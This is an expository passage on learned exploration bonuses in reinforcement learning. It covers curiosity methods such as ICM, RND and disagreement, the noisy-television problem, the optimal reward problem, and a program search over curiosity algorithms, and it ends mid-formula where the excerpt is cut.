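# Program search and meta-gradient learning of curiosity and exploration bonuses

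## Exploration bonuses and the two learning loops

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. These programs often learn faster if they also receive a second reward for exploring, such as for reaching new places or encountering events they can't yet predict. On some tasks, they learn nothing without it. People usually write the formula for this second reward by hand, but since 2009 a smaller number of researchers have tried to have a computer find it, by searching over short programs, by gradient-based optimization, or by simulated evolution. They want to know what kinds of reward this produces and whether those rewards help on tasks other than the ones used to find them.

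### Agents, returns and policies

The learning program is the agent. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number. That number is the extrinsic reward, and it defines the task: points in a video game, or +1 for reaching the exit of a maze. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, nowadays mostly a neural network that outputs a probability for each action in the current state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to an end such as "game over". Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

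G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) also uses a longer unit, the lifetime, which is everything one agent experiences from random initialisation to the end of training, usually over many episodes. The lifetime return is the sum of extrinsic reward over that whole period. An agent that takes most of its lifetime to become skilled has a poor lifetime return.

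Most of the agents below learn by policy gradient. If θ stands for the weights of the policy network and π(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s, the method moves θ in the direction

E[ G · ∇ log π(a|s) ],

where G is the return that followed the action and E is an average over the agent's experience. In words: for each action the agent tried, work out which change to the weights would make that action more probable, and make the change in proportion to what the agent earned afterwards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of this family, collects a batch of experience and then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) sets out, it clips the ratio between each action's new and old probability, so that the agent gains nothing by pushing the ratio far from 1 and the policy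 changes only moderately with each update.

### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

The formula also shows that the agent learns nothing from a batch in which every return is zero, because every term is then zero and the weights don't change. A new agent acts more or less at random, so it can start learning only if random actions happen to reach the reward. Suppose an agent in a corridor must choose the correct move out of four twenty times in a row, and any mistake ends the episode. The chance of getting through at random is one in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

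Real environments tolerate more mistakes than that, but often not enough for random exploration to succeed. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a maze of deadly rooms. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million.

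The distance to the reward matters more here than the reward's rarity, and *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) varied that distance directly. The agent had to find a vest in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, and its only reward was +1 for reaching the vest. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm (A3C) could learn the task when each episode started at a random one of 17 spots, some of them close to the vest. When every episode started in a room 270 steps away by the best route, A3C finished with a score of 0%, while A3C with an exploration bonus scored 100%. At 350 steps, A3C alone again never succeeded, and A3C with the bonus reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, which presumably means two out of three, since each algorithm was run three times.

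### Paying for exploration

An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it has found the task's reward. The agent usually learns from the sum of this extrinsic reward and the bonus. The bonus is an intrinsic reward, meaning that the agent computes it instead of receiving it from the environment. It should be high where the agent has little experience and shrink as experience accumulates. Researchers have found several quite different quantities that behave this way.

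The simplest is a count. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a count-based novelty bonus pays

β / √n(s),

with β setting the scale. The first visit pays β, the fourth half of that, and the hundredth a tenth. Some earlier work used 1/n(s), which fades faster and pays only a hundredth of β on the hundredth visit. Counting works well when states are few and distinct. It fails on camera images, where hardly any frame repeats exactly and so nearly everything looks new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) offered a repair, the pseudo-count: a statistical model estimates how familiar a state looks, and the method converts changes in that estimate into something that works like a count.

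Another approach trains a model to predict what will happen next and pays the agent for the model's errors. Predicting raw pixels is a bad idea, because (in an example from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues) an agent looking at leaves in a breeze would fail to predict them forever and collect a bonus for it forever. Their method, the intrinsic curiosity module or ICM, first learns which parts of the image matter. One network compresses each image s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and trains on the task of guessing, from φ before and φ after, which action the agent took. Researchers call this inverse dynamics. Leaves carry no information about the agent's action, so the network has no reason to encode them. A second network, the forward model, takes φ(s) and the action and predicts the next φ. The bonus is its squared error,

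(η/2) · ‖ predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²,

where s′ is the next state and η another scale factor. To test the idea, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score from the 270-step start, while a version that predicted pixels, and had managed the same maze without noise, struggled.

Random network distillation (RND) drops the prediction of the future altogether. It uses two networks that look at the same observation x. The target network f keeps its random initial weights forever, so its output means nothing in particular. The predictor g trains, on whatever the agent happens to see, to reproduce that output. The bonus is

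‖ g(x) − f(x) ‖².

The predictor's error is small on observations like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so it acts as a soft visit count that works on images. If the predictor learned to copy the target on all inputs, the bonus would disappear everywhere at once. Burda and colleagues checked for this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit, and the error on that other digit fell only as its own examples accumulated.

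Disagreement, proposed by Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, uses several forward models in place of one. They trained five, each from different initial weights and on a different random resample of the agent's data, and paid the agent the variance of the predictions:

average over models i of ‖ fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a) ‖²,

where f̄ is the mean prediction. Where the agent has plenty of data the models agree and the bonus vanishes. What actually happened next does not appear in the formula, a difference from ICM that matters a good deal below.

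Learning progress and empowerment also recur in this literature. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) defines learning progress as the increase in the log-probability a model assigns to an event after training on that event. *Empowerment* (2013) defines empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, or roughly how many bits of influence the agent has over what it will perceive.

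In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone, with no extrinsic reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents using inverse-dynamics features collected more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. This may be only modest evidence for curiosity as a general-purpose drive, because, as Burda and colleagues suggest, game designers lay out levels so that players keep meeting new things as they make progress, which ties novelty to points. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, this link was missing or the agent explored badly, and the curious agent could do worse than a random one. The value of a bonus depends on the environments in which it is tried, and the same will hold for bonuses that a computer finds.

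### The noisy television

Prediction error has a well-known flaw as an exploration bonus because it doesn't distinguish between two reasons a model can be wrong. The model may not have seen enough data, which is the case the designer wants to reward, or its target may be random, in which case no amount of data will help. The standard thought experiment is a television showing static. Every frame is unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error has an incentive to keep watching.

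Elmoznino and colleagues give the exact decomposition for surprisal, the negative log-probability that a model assigned to what happened. (Squared error is a version of this, up to constants, if the model is a Gaussian of fixed width.) For an ideal Bayesian predictor,

expected surprisal = information gain + leftover entropy.

Information gain is how much the new observation reveals about the rules of the environment, and it falls towards zero as the agent learns them. Leftover entropy is the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the rules perfectly. For a coin known to be fair, the information gain is zero and the entropy is one bit, so the agent receives a bonus of one bit per toss, however many times it tosses the coin. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces this problem in a 30 × 30 grid world, where each visit to a cell in the right half produces a fresh pattern of 200 random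 black-or-white pixels. The best guess is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, about 7.07, on every visit, however long the model trains.

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a nine-room 3D maze that gave a reward of +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Without a television in the maze, PPO trained on the extrinsic reward alone never found the goal in any trial, but with a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television on a wall of the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics features and random features, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough.

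ICM is still vulnerable to the noise here because this agent holds the remote control, and ICM ignores only what the agent cannot influence. A change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so features trained to identify the agent's actions tend to encode the screen, including its noise.

The authors had to build this trap because they had not seen the effect in their game experiments. A couple of months later the RND paper found it in an ordinary Atari game. Its experiments used "sticky" actions, meaning that the emulator now and then repeats the previous action in place of the one the agent chose. With a bonus for errors in predicting the next state, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge ended up going back and forth between two rooms: at the boundary it could not know whether one more step would carry it across, so the error there never went away. Burda and colleagues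 report these final mean scores:

| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO + next-state error | PPO + RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the wrong bonus was much worse than no bonus. RND avoided this problem because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the observation. However, it made a large difference in only three of the six games, and in Pitfall! no agent found any points. RND also didn't produce planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must save two keys for the last two doors and pass up easier doors on the way, which the RND agent did only rarely and by chance.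 RND may also still fail with some televisions, since a screen that never repeats itself keeps supplying unfamiliar inputs even if the target is deterministic.

Disagreement handles noise differently. When an outcome is random, all five models gradually learn to predict its average, so they come to agree while remaining wrong about each particular case. Pathak and colleagues showed this on a toy task with handwritten digits, in which an image of a 0 always led to another 0 and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough data, the disagreement bonus was close to zero for both, whereas prediction error still gave a bonus for the 1s. They also reran the maze and found that the two bonuses performed about equally without the television, but disagreement did better with it.

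Rewarding learning progress would solve the problem in principle, because static never becomes more predictable. Schmidhuber proposed it for this purpose in 1991. But it takes a lot of computation, because the agent must measure its model's error before and after training on each new piece of experience. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid the retraining by using a sequence model that learns from its context, and proved that in general environments no reward built from finitely many of such a model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of information gain. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes its own learning-progress method, still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

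### The inner loop and the outer loop

Besides choosing a bonus, the designer must decide how much weight to give it relative to the task reward. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues gave the extrinsic reward a weight of 1 and the bonus 0.01, said they had not tuned these weights, and left the best combination to future work. The effect of the discount factor γ also seems hard to predict without experiments. In the RND experiments, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for extrinsic rewards, which gives distant rewards more weight, greatly improved the results, but the same change for the bonus made them worse.

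Hence the idea of handing these decisions to a second learning process. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning: one agent, over one lifetime, learns a policy from whatever reward it is given. The outer loop changes that reward. In its simplest form it goes as follows. Take a candidate reward function and a freshly initialised agent. Let the agent train on the candidate for a whole lifetime. Add up the extrinsic reward it collected on the way, and use the total to decide which candidate to try next. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, write the goal as

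max over C of E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ],

where C is the part of the agent that computes its reward, the r's are extrinsic rewards, T is the length of the lifetime, and the average runs over a range of environments as well as over chance. (Earlier work had posed the general version as the optimal reward problem.)

The inner agent maximises the reward that C outputs, while the outer loop maximises extrinsic reward, which the agent may never observe directly. An agent that is entirely greedy about C's reward can still explore thoroughly, provided that C rewards exploration. The outer loop keeps a bonus only if agents trained on it go on to collect more extrinsic reward, and gives no credit for novelty or surprise in themselves. So if the outer loop produces a novelty bonus that nobody built in, that is some evidence that novelty was useful to that learner in those environments. Gathering this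 evidence takes a lot of compute, since in the simplest form, evaluating one candidate can take millions of steps of inner-loop training.

There are three kinds of outer loop. Program search writes each candidate as a short program in a purpose-built language, tests many candidates on learning agents and keeps the best. Alet and colleagues did this with PPO as the fixed inner algorithm. A meta-gradient method, such as that of Zheng and colleagues, represents the reward function as a neural network and differentiates through the agent's policy updates to calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed the extrinsic reward collected later. Evolution keeps a population of reward functions, trains agents with each one, and fills the next generation with altered copies of those whose agents did best. Alet and colleagues suggest that animal curiosity arose in a similar way, because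 exploring early in life led to higher rewards over the rest of it.

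## Why the best reward for a learner can differ from its task

An outer loop is worth its compute only if some other reward makes an agent better at the task than the task's own reward does. A small invented example shows how a designer who wants points can get more of them by rewarding the agent for something else.

On each pull, a learner chooses between an option it knows gives a reward of 0.4 and ten closed boxes. One box gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and the other nine give nothing. The learner is greedy, so it always chooses the option with the highest current estimate, and its estimate for an unopened box is 0. With only the task's reward, it never opens a box because 0.4 is greater than 0, and its total reward over 20 pulls is 8.

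With a bonus of 0.5 for opening a new box, an unopened box looks worth 0.5 to the learner, so it opens one after another until it finds the good one. It then stays with that box, because 1 per pull is more than the bonus. If the good box is the k-th one opened, the learner earns 1 on that pull and every later one, for a total of 21 − k. The average k is 5.5, so the expected total is 15.5, not counting the bonus.

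Over 5 pulls, the same bonus lowers the learner's average total from 2.0 to 1.5. The learner has a one in ten chance of first finding the good box on any given pull, and it then earns a total of 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1, depending on how early it finds the box. The bonus breaks even at seven pulls. Its effect also depends on the number of boxes. With a hundred boxes and one prize, the bonus would cut the 20-pull total from 8 to 2.1. The size of the bonus matters too. A bonus below 0.4 changes nothing, and one above 1 keeps the learner opening boxes after it has found the prize, which reduces the 20-pull total to 11. The best bonus therefore depends on the learner, the environment and the lifetime.

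### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this dependence into a definition. It has four ingredients. There is a learner A, with its algorithm fixed, and a space R of reward functions that A could use. There is a probability distribution P over environments. And there is a fitness function F, which gives a score to the whole history h of a lifetime. A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the problem as

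r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ], with environment E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩,

where ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for learner A living in environment E on reward r. In words, r* is the reward on which new learners score highest on average.

Fitness can be any function of the history. The name is an analogy with reproductive success, but in these experiments fitness is mostly a count of how often the agent eats, which makes it the lifetime return described in the previous section.

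Singh and colleagues require R to contain the fitness-based reward, which rewards the learner for exactly what F counts, so the optimal reward never does worse than the fitness-based one. This guarantee is true by definition and leaves open how large the gain is and what the optimal reward encourages. On the second question, they hypothesized that the reward function should capture what all the environments have in common, while the learner picks up what is particular to its own.

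### Water, boxes and worms

In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each with one value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one penalised thirst, as did every other one that beat the best fitness-based reward. The best penalty was 0.04, and agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank when they should have been eating.

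Their second experiment, which the 2010 paper reports in more detail, replaced food and water with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one time step, in which the agent can eat, and then it is open and empty. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The agent learned by Q-learning. It kept a table estimating future reward for each action in each state, and usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one. A reward function was now a list of seven numbers for the possible combinations of hunger and box states. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 of these functions, each with its best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid.

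They did this under two conditions. In one, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so that nothing the agent did there could add to its fitness until later. The best rewards were these:

| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
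| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both columns, a hungry agent gets the most reward when it has just opened a box. In the second condition, this led the agent to "play" with the boxes during the 10,000 steps without food, so it already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent had to learn much of this afterward. In both conditions, the agent collected more food over its lifetime with the best reward than with the best fitness-based reward.

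The boxes account for only part of the advantage over a naive reward. Even the best fitness-based rewards gave a hungry agent a small penalty on every step (0.005 or 0.01). The agent's estimates start near zero, so with this penalty everything it has tried soon looks worse than whatever it hasn't, and it explores. Rewards that were positive for eating and zero otherwise did much worse, presumably because they lacked this effect. Subtracting a constant from every reward can greatly affect how this agent learns, even though it doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run.

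Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reran the boxes world with a related learning algorithm, and their figures suggest a fairly modest gain from searching for a better reward. Total lifetime fitness was 11,847 with a simple hand-written reward based on fitness and 13,374 with the best reward from the exhaustive search, about 13% more. It was 13,833 with a reward they found by differentiating through the learner's updates. With that reward, the learner learned very fast in some box layouts, which made up for learning poorly in others.

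Dabney and Barto also dispute how Singh and colleagues interpreted the agent's behavior. Under the best reward, the agent ran back and forth between the boxes, while under the fitness-based reward it mostly waited at a single box for it to close. Singh and colleagues considered running the better policy in most layouts, because the average walk takes less than the ten steps that a box stays open on average. Dabney and Barto calculated a probability of 0.684 that the current box closes before the agent could reach the other, and concluded that waiting is optimal. (The formula and distances they print give about 0.57.) Neither argument seems to settle which policy gets the agent more meals per step. The walk is clearly shorter than the average wait in half of the layouts, where the boxes are 5 or 7 steps apart, and clearly longer in a sixth of them, where the boxes are 15 steps apart.

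The other experiment in the 2010 paper bears more directly on exploration. The environment is a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors, each three cells long, with a worm at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm until it is standing on the worm's cell. This makes the environment non-Markovian, because the agent's current observation doesn't include where it has looked since its last meal, which it needs to rule out places the worm cannot be.

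The learner ignores that. It counts how often each action has led from one observation to another, treats these frequencies as a complete model of the world, and always takes the action that is best according to the model. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. Only the ratio and the signs of the weights matter to this learner, so the search had to cover just the points on a circle, plus zero. Average results over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps were:

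| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (not done recently) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The agent rewarded only for its task, eating, ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent acting at random. After it found food in a place, its model kept predicting food there, so the agent got stuck. The best reward gave almost seven times as much weight to doing something the agent hadn't done lately as to eating, and with it the agent searched the corridors systematically and never stopped.

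So the search selected a positive weight on a kind of novelty, a decade before the program searches and meta-gradient studies of 2020. This counts as a rediscovery, since Sutton had used a similar bonus in 1990, but the evidence is weak because Singh and colleagues put the recency term into the formula themselves, expecting exploration to help. The search could only determine its sign and its weight relative to eating. Unlike the count-based bonus of the previous section, which fades permanently as visits accumulate, this bonus recovers when the agent stays away, as it should if worms keep moving.

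### Rewards for limited learners

An agent can do badly even when its reward is exactly what the designer wants. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, attributes this to the agent's limits, which prevent it from finding the behaviour that maximises that reward. A different reward can then lead the agent to behave better by the designer's standard.

The argument for this compares agents by how much of the designer's reward they can expect to collect. An unlimited agent follows the best of all possible rules for turning a history of experience into actions. By definition, no agent collects more than the amount it does, B, so no change of reward can improve it. A limited agent has a fixed algorithm and a fixed computing budget. It collects an amount A of the designer's reward when given that reward to learn from, and an amount C when given whichever reward leads it to collect the most.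 Then A ≤ C ≤ B, so a designed reward can help only if A is less than B.

An unlimited agent has to make the best use of what it has seen, which includes deciding when to explore, but it doesn't need to know everything about its environment. In the ten-box example, consider a planner that knows there is one prize among the boxes and how many pulls remain. Without any bonus, it would open boxes when it has 20 pulls, earning 15.5, and leave them alone when it has 5, earning 2.0. The greedy learner needs a bonus because it values an unopened box at 0, even though the box might be worth 1 on every remaining pull.

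Almost by definition, an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from its task, but a limited one can. Sorg measured how much by varying the limit in the corridor world, this time with the worm in view. The agent planned between 0 and 9 steps ahead, and from the worst position it needed 8 to reach the worm. At depth 0 it acted at random whatever its reward was, and from depth 8 on the designer's reward was optimal. At the depths in between, the recency bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two or more steps further. With the worm hidden again, the bonus made up for most of the learner's defect, but a better learner still ate more. Over 200,000 steps, the agent with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, while an agent that kept track of where the worm could still be, and was rewarded only for eating, ate 0.1153.

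A limited learner sometimes does better when its reward discourages it from visiting places it can't predict. Sorg built another version of the corridor world in which the middle two cells form a dark room and look identical to the agent, so its model can't predict where it will come out. Under the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side and ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward the search found had a weight of 0.267 on eating, 0.047 on a fading bonus for actions seldom tried, and −0.963 on places where the model's predictions were persistently poor. With this reward, the agent went around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step. A prediction-error bonus would instead have rewarded the agent for going where its model predicted poorly.

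Sorg also ran an experiment that works like the ten boxes on a larger scale. An agent on a grid can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry one to a pond as bait and eat a fish, worth 1. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Up to 25,000 steps, the best reward made the agent eat worms, and from 26,000 on it made the agent fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward punished eating fish, reversing the designer's preference, because the agent had time to learn to fish but not to profit from it. For longer lifetimes, the best reward punished eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait on the way to the pond. Agents given the designer's reward, even with the most favourable constant added, began to fish only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps. The switch also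 came later for agents that took more random actions, since these agents tend to lose their bait.

These rewards change which policy is optimal. The better-known technique of reward shaping, as Ng, Harada and Russell defined it in 1999, speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy. In Q-learning and similar methods, shaping rewards are equivalent to different initial value estimates, and their influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that this is little use to an agent that will never reach the optimal policy. In the world of hidden worms, the agent's model never becomes correct, so the reward has to keep correcting for it permanently.

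All of these experiments tested every reward over whole lifetimes, which soon becomes too slow as the number of weights grows. Other researchers turned to genetic programming, while Sorg and colleagues proposed in 2010 to adjust the weights by gradient ascent during the agent's single lifetime. Their agents plan a few steps ahead to compute a score Q(a; β) for each action a, where β is the list of reward weights. They then pick actions with probability proportional to exp(τ · Q(a; β)), where τ is a constant. Since planning turns the reward into behaviour by a known calculation, the reward weights are in effect parameters of the policy, and an ordinary policy-gradient method can adjust them to increase the designer's reward. The method differentiates through the agent's planning but does not account for how the reward affects what the agent learns.

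### Is intrinsic reward different in kind?

Singh and colleagues also wanted to settle an argument about motivation in animals. Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated if an animal does it for its own sake. Harlow's monkeys in 1950 worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. Singh and colleagues argue that such behaviour differs from working for food only in degree, because evolution favours reproductive success and everything animals find rewarding merely predicts it. Sex is a fairly direct predictor, and childhood play a more remote one. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, describes the same continuum, from behaviours with direct, simple links to evolutionary success to those with indirect, complex ones.

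They reject two sharper ways of distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. The brain generates all reward signals, and the pleasure of food depends on hunger as well as on food, so they don't classify rewards by whether they come from outside or inside the animal. They also reject the idea that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food before. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that connection, and exploring stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas learned rewards normally wear off.

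The boxes world fits the continuum in one respect, because eating and opening boxes are entries in one list of seven numbers and the search handled them the same way. But the labels in the 2009 paper fit poorly with how directly each event leads to a meal. The paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, yet opening a box comes one step before a meal, while after a drink the agent must still walk to the food. Opening a box is more remote from a meal than drinking only when the boxes are empty for half a lifetime. The usual labels seem to track something else as well, perhaps whether the event satisfies a bodily need.

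An event's directness also doesn't determine how large its reward should be. In the world of hidden worms, the remote event (doing something not done recently) got a weight of 0.989 and the direct one 0.147. In the ten-box example, opening a new box has the same relation to the prize whether 5 or 20 pulls remain, yet the bonus helps in one case and hurts in the other. These cases better fit another formulation by Singh and colleagues, that an activity becomes rewarding to the extent that it helps the agent succeed, given how the agent learns.

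The claim is also more plausible for animals than for the agents in the experiments. An animal's meal is only a means to having offspring, whereas a simulated worm adds one to fitness because Singh and colleagues defined fitness that way. That would stay true if they changed the learner, its lifespan or the grid. The weight of 0.989 on untried actions was found by search, and any of those changes would be a reason to search for it again.

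## Searching a space of curiosity programs

Singh and colleagues wrote the recency term into their reward formula by hand, so their search could choose only its sign and weight. Ten years later, Ferran Alet, Martin Schneider, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Leslie Kaelbling at MIT had a computer build the formula. They gave it about thirty building blocks, such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures, and tested tens of thousands of short programs built from them. The best were two kinds of exploration bonus that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed before.

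Alet and colleagues hypothesize that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life helps later. If so, a good form of curiosity should be useful in many different environments, and this influenced their choice of search space. Earlier work on learning to learn had mostly transferred neural network weights between tasks, which had worked only for similar tasks, such as two mazes or two slopes. A network built for camera images can't take a list of joint angles as input, but a rule like "reward the agent for the error of a model it is training" makes sense in both cases. A general rule would also justify a search that takes a lot of computation, because the search only has to be run once and many agents can use the result.

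Alet and colleagues left the inner learner out of the search and always used PPO. In a draft submitted for review, they explain that searching for a whole learning agent was computationally infeasible and that they trusted the standard algorithms as a foundation. The learner must tolerate a changing reward, because the bonus for the same event shifts as the agent gains experience.

### A language for bonuses

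Each candidate consists of an intrinsic-reward program and a reward combiner. The program takes the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, and outputs the bonus i. The combiner takes i, the extrinsic reward r and the elapsed fraction t/T of the lifetime, and outputs r̂, the single number that PPO learns to maximise. This split allowed Alet and colleagues to search for the two parts separately.

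Both parts are graphs, which one can picture as boxes with arrows between them that never form a circle. There are four kinds of box:

- Input modules supply s, a and s′ (or, in the combiner, i and r).
- Storage modules keep something from one time step to the next, either a queue of recent values or the weights of a neural network, which start out random.
- Functional modules calculate. They run a network on its input, subtract one number from another, or measure the distance between two vectors.
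- Update modules change what the program has stored. They add a value to a queue, or mark a number as a loss for gradient descent to reduce.

At each time step, the program computes the value of its output box and passes it to PPO. The program then updates its queues and takes one gradient step on its trainable weights to reduce the sum of its losses.

These weight updates also serve as memory. If a program trains a network on each state the agent visits, the network's errors will be smaller on familiar states than on new ones. The program can turn that difference into a reward without keeping a list of visited states. Alet and colleagues point out that this kind of memory works well over lifetimes of millions of steps.

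To let one program run in very different environments, the language gives every input and output a type, and the environment determines what some of the types mean:

| Type | In a grid world shown as an image | On a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | An image, read by a convolutional network | A list of joint values, read by a fully connected network |
| Action | One of a few moves, with the negative log-probability of the chosen move as the prediction loss | A list of continuous numbers, with mean squared error as the prediction loss |
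| Features (intermediate results) | 32 numbers | 32 numbers |
| Real number | One number | One number |

A program that contains the instruction "predict the action from the state" needs no rewriting when the agent gets a different body, but it must train its networks from scratch because only the code carries over.

Random network distillation (RND), whose bonus is the error in imitating a fixed random network, is a short program in this language. Its only input is s′. Two network modules, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, each map s′ to 32 numbers, and a distance module computes the distance between the two outputs. This distance is both the program's output and its loss. After the bonus goes to PPO, gradient descent adjusts θ₂ to make the distance a little smaller, while θ₁ keeps its random initial values because no gradient reaches it. The program therefore stores information about where the agent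 has been only in θ₂.

The language can also express inverse-dynamics curiosity and disagreement, the other two network-based bonuses described at the start of this report. Alet and colleagues list count-based bonuses, learning progress and methods that set goals for the agent among the kinds of curiosity it doesn't cover. Their search therefore provides no evidence about whether learning progress, the principled answer to the noisy-television problem, is better or worse than the programs it found.

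### Narrowing down 52,000 programs

Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven operations to keep them readable and the search manageable. Even so, training agents on every candidate in the most demanding environments would have taken decades of GPU time. Improving a program gradually was unlikely to work well, because adding or removing one operation can completely change what a program does. So they listed the possible programs, threw out those that could not be any good, and tried the rest in an environment that needed little compute, starting with the most promising.

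They could discard many programs without training any agent. The same calculation can be written in many ways, so they looked for duplicates by running two programs with the same random seed and the same made-up data for a few dozen steps and comparing the outputs. According to the review draft, this test might occasionally remove a program that isn't an exact duplicate, but a very similar one would remain in the search.

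They also discarded programs with a degenerate loss, which a network can minimise while ignoring its input. For instance, if the loss is the squared size of a network's output, the network can learn to output zero for every state, and then it holds no information about where the agent has been. About 52,000 programs remained after both checks.

The low-compute environment was a grid world in which the agent sees an image of a room and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Each lifetime lasted only 2,500 steps, and the score was the number of distinct cells the agent visited in that time. PPO received no task reward and learned only from the candidate's bonus.

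This score differs from the stated objective of Alet and colleagues, which is the sum of extrinsic reward over a lifetime. That objective credits exploration only when it leads to reward, while this score measured only exploration. The search can therefore show which short programs make PPO cover a room, but not that an agent benefits from covering it. Support for the evolutionary hypothesis has to come from environments with a task, where Alet and colleagues later tested the selected programs.

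The search used predicted scores to decide which programs to try first. A nearest-neighbour predictor estimated each program's score from the ten tested programs most similar to it in how often they used each operation. This method is crude because it ignores how the operations are connected, so two quite different programs made of the same parts get the same prediction. On new programs, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.54, so the predictions accounted for a little under 30% of the variation.

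The predictor still saved a lot of work. On results from an earlier search, trying half of the programs in the predicted order found 88% of the top 1%, compared with 50% for a naive order. For the main search, Alet and colleagues followed the predictor 90% of the time, picked a program at random the other 10%, and stopped after 26,000 programs. They presumably missed about an eighth of the best ones.

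They also stopped hopeless runs early. The work was split among four machines, and each kept a list of its 625 best programs so far. After every episode, it compared the program it was testing with the average of those 625 at the same point in the lifetime, and stopped the test if

mean of this program ≤ mean of the top 625 − 2 · SD of the top 625 − SD of this program,

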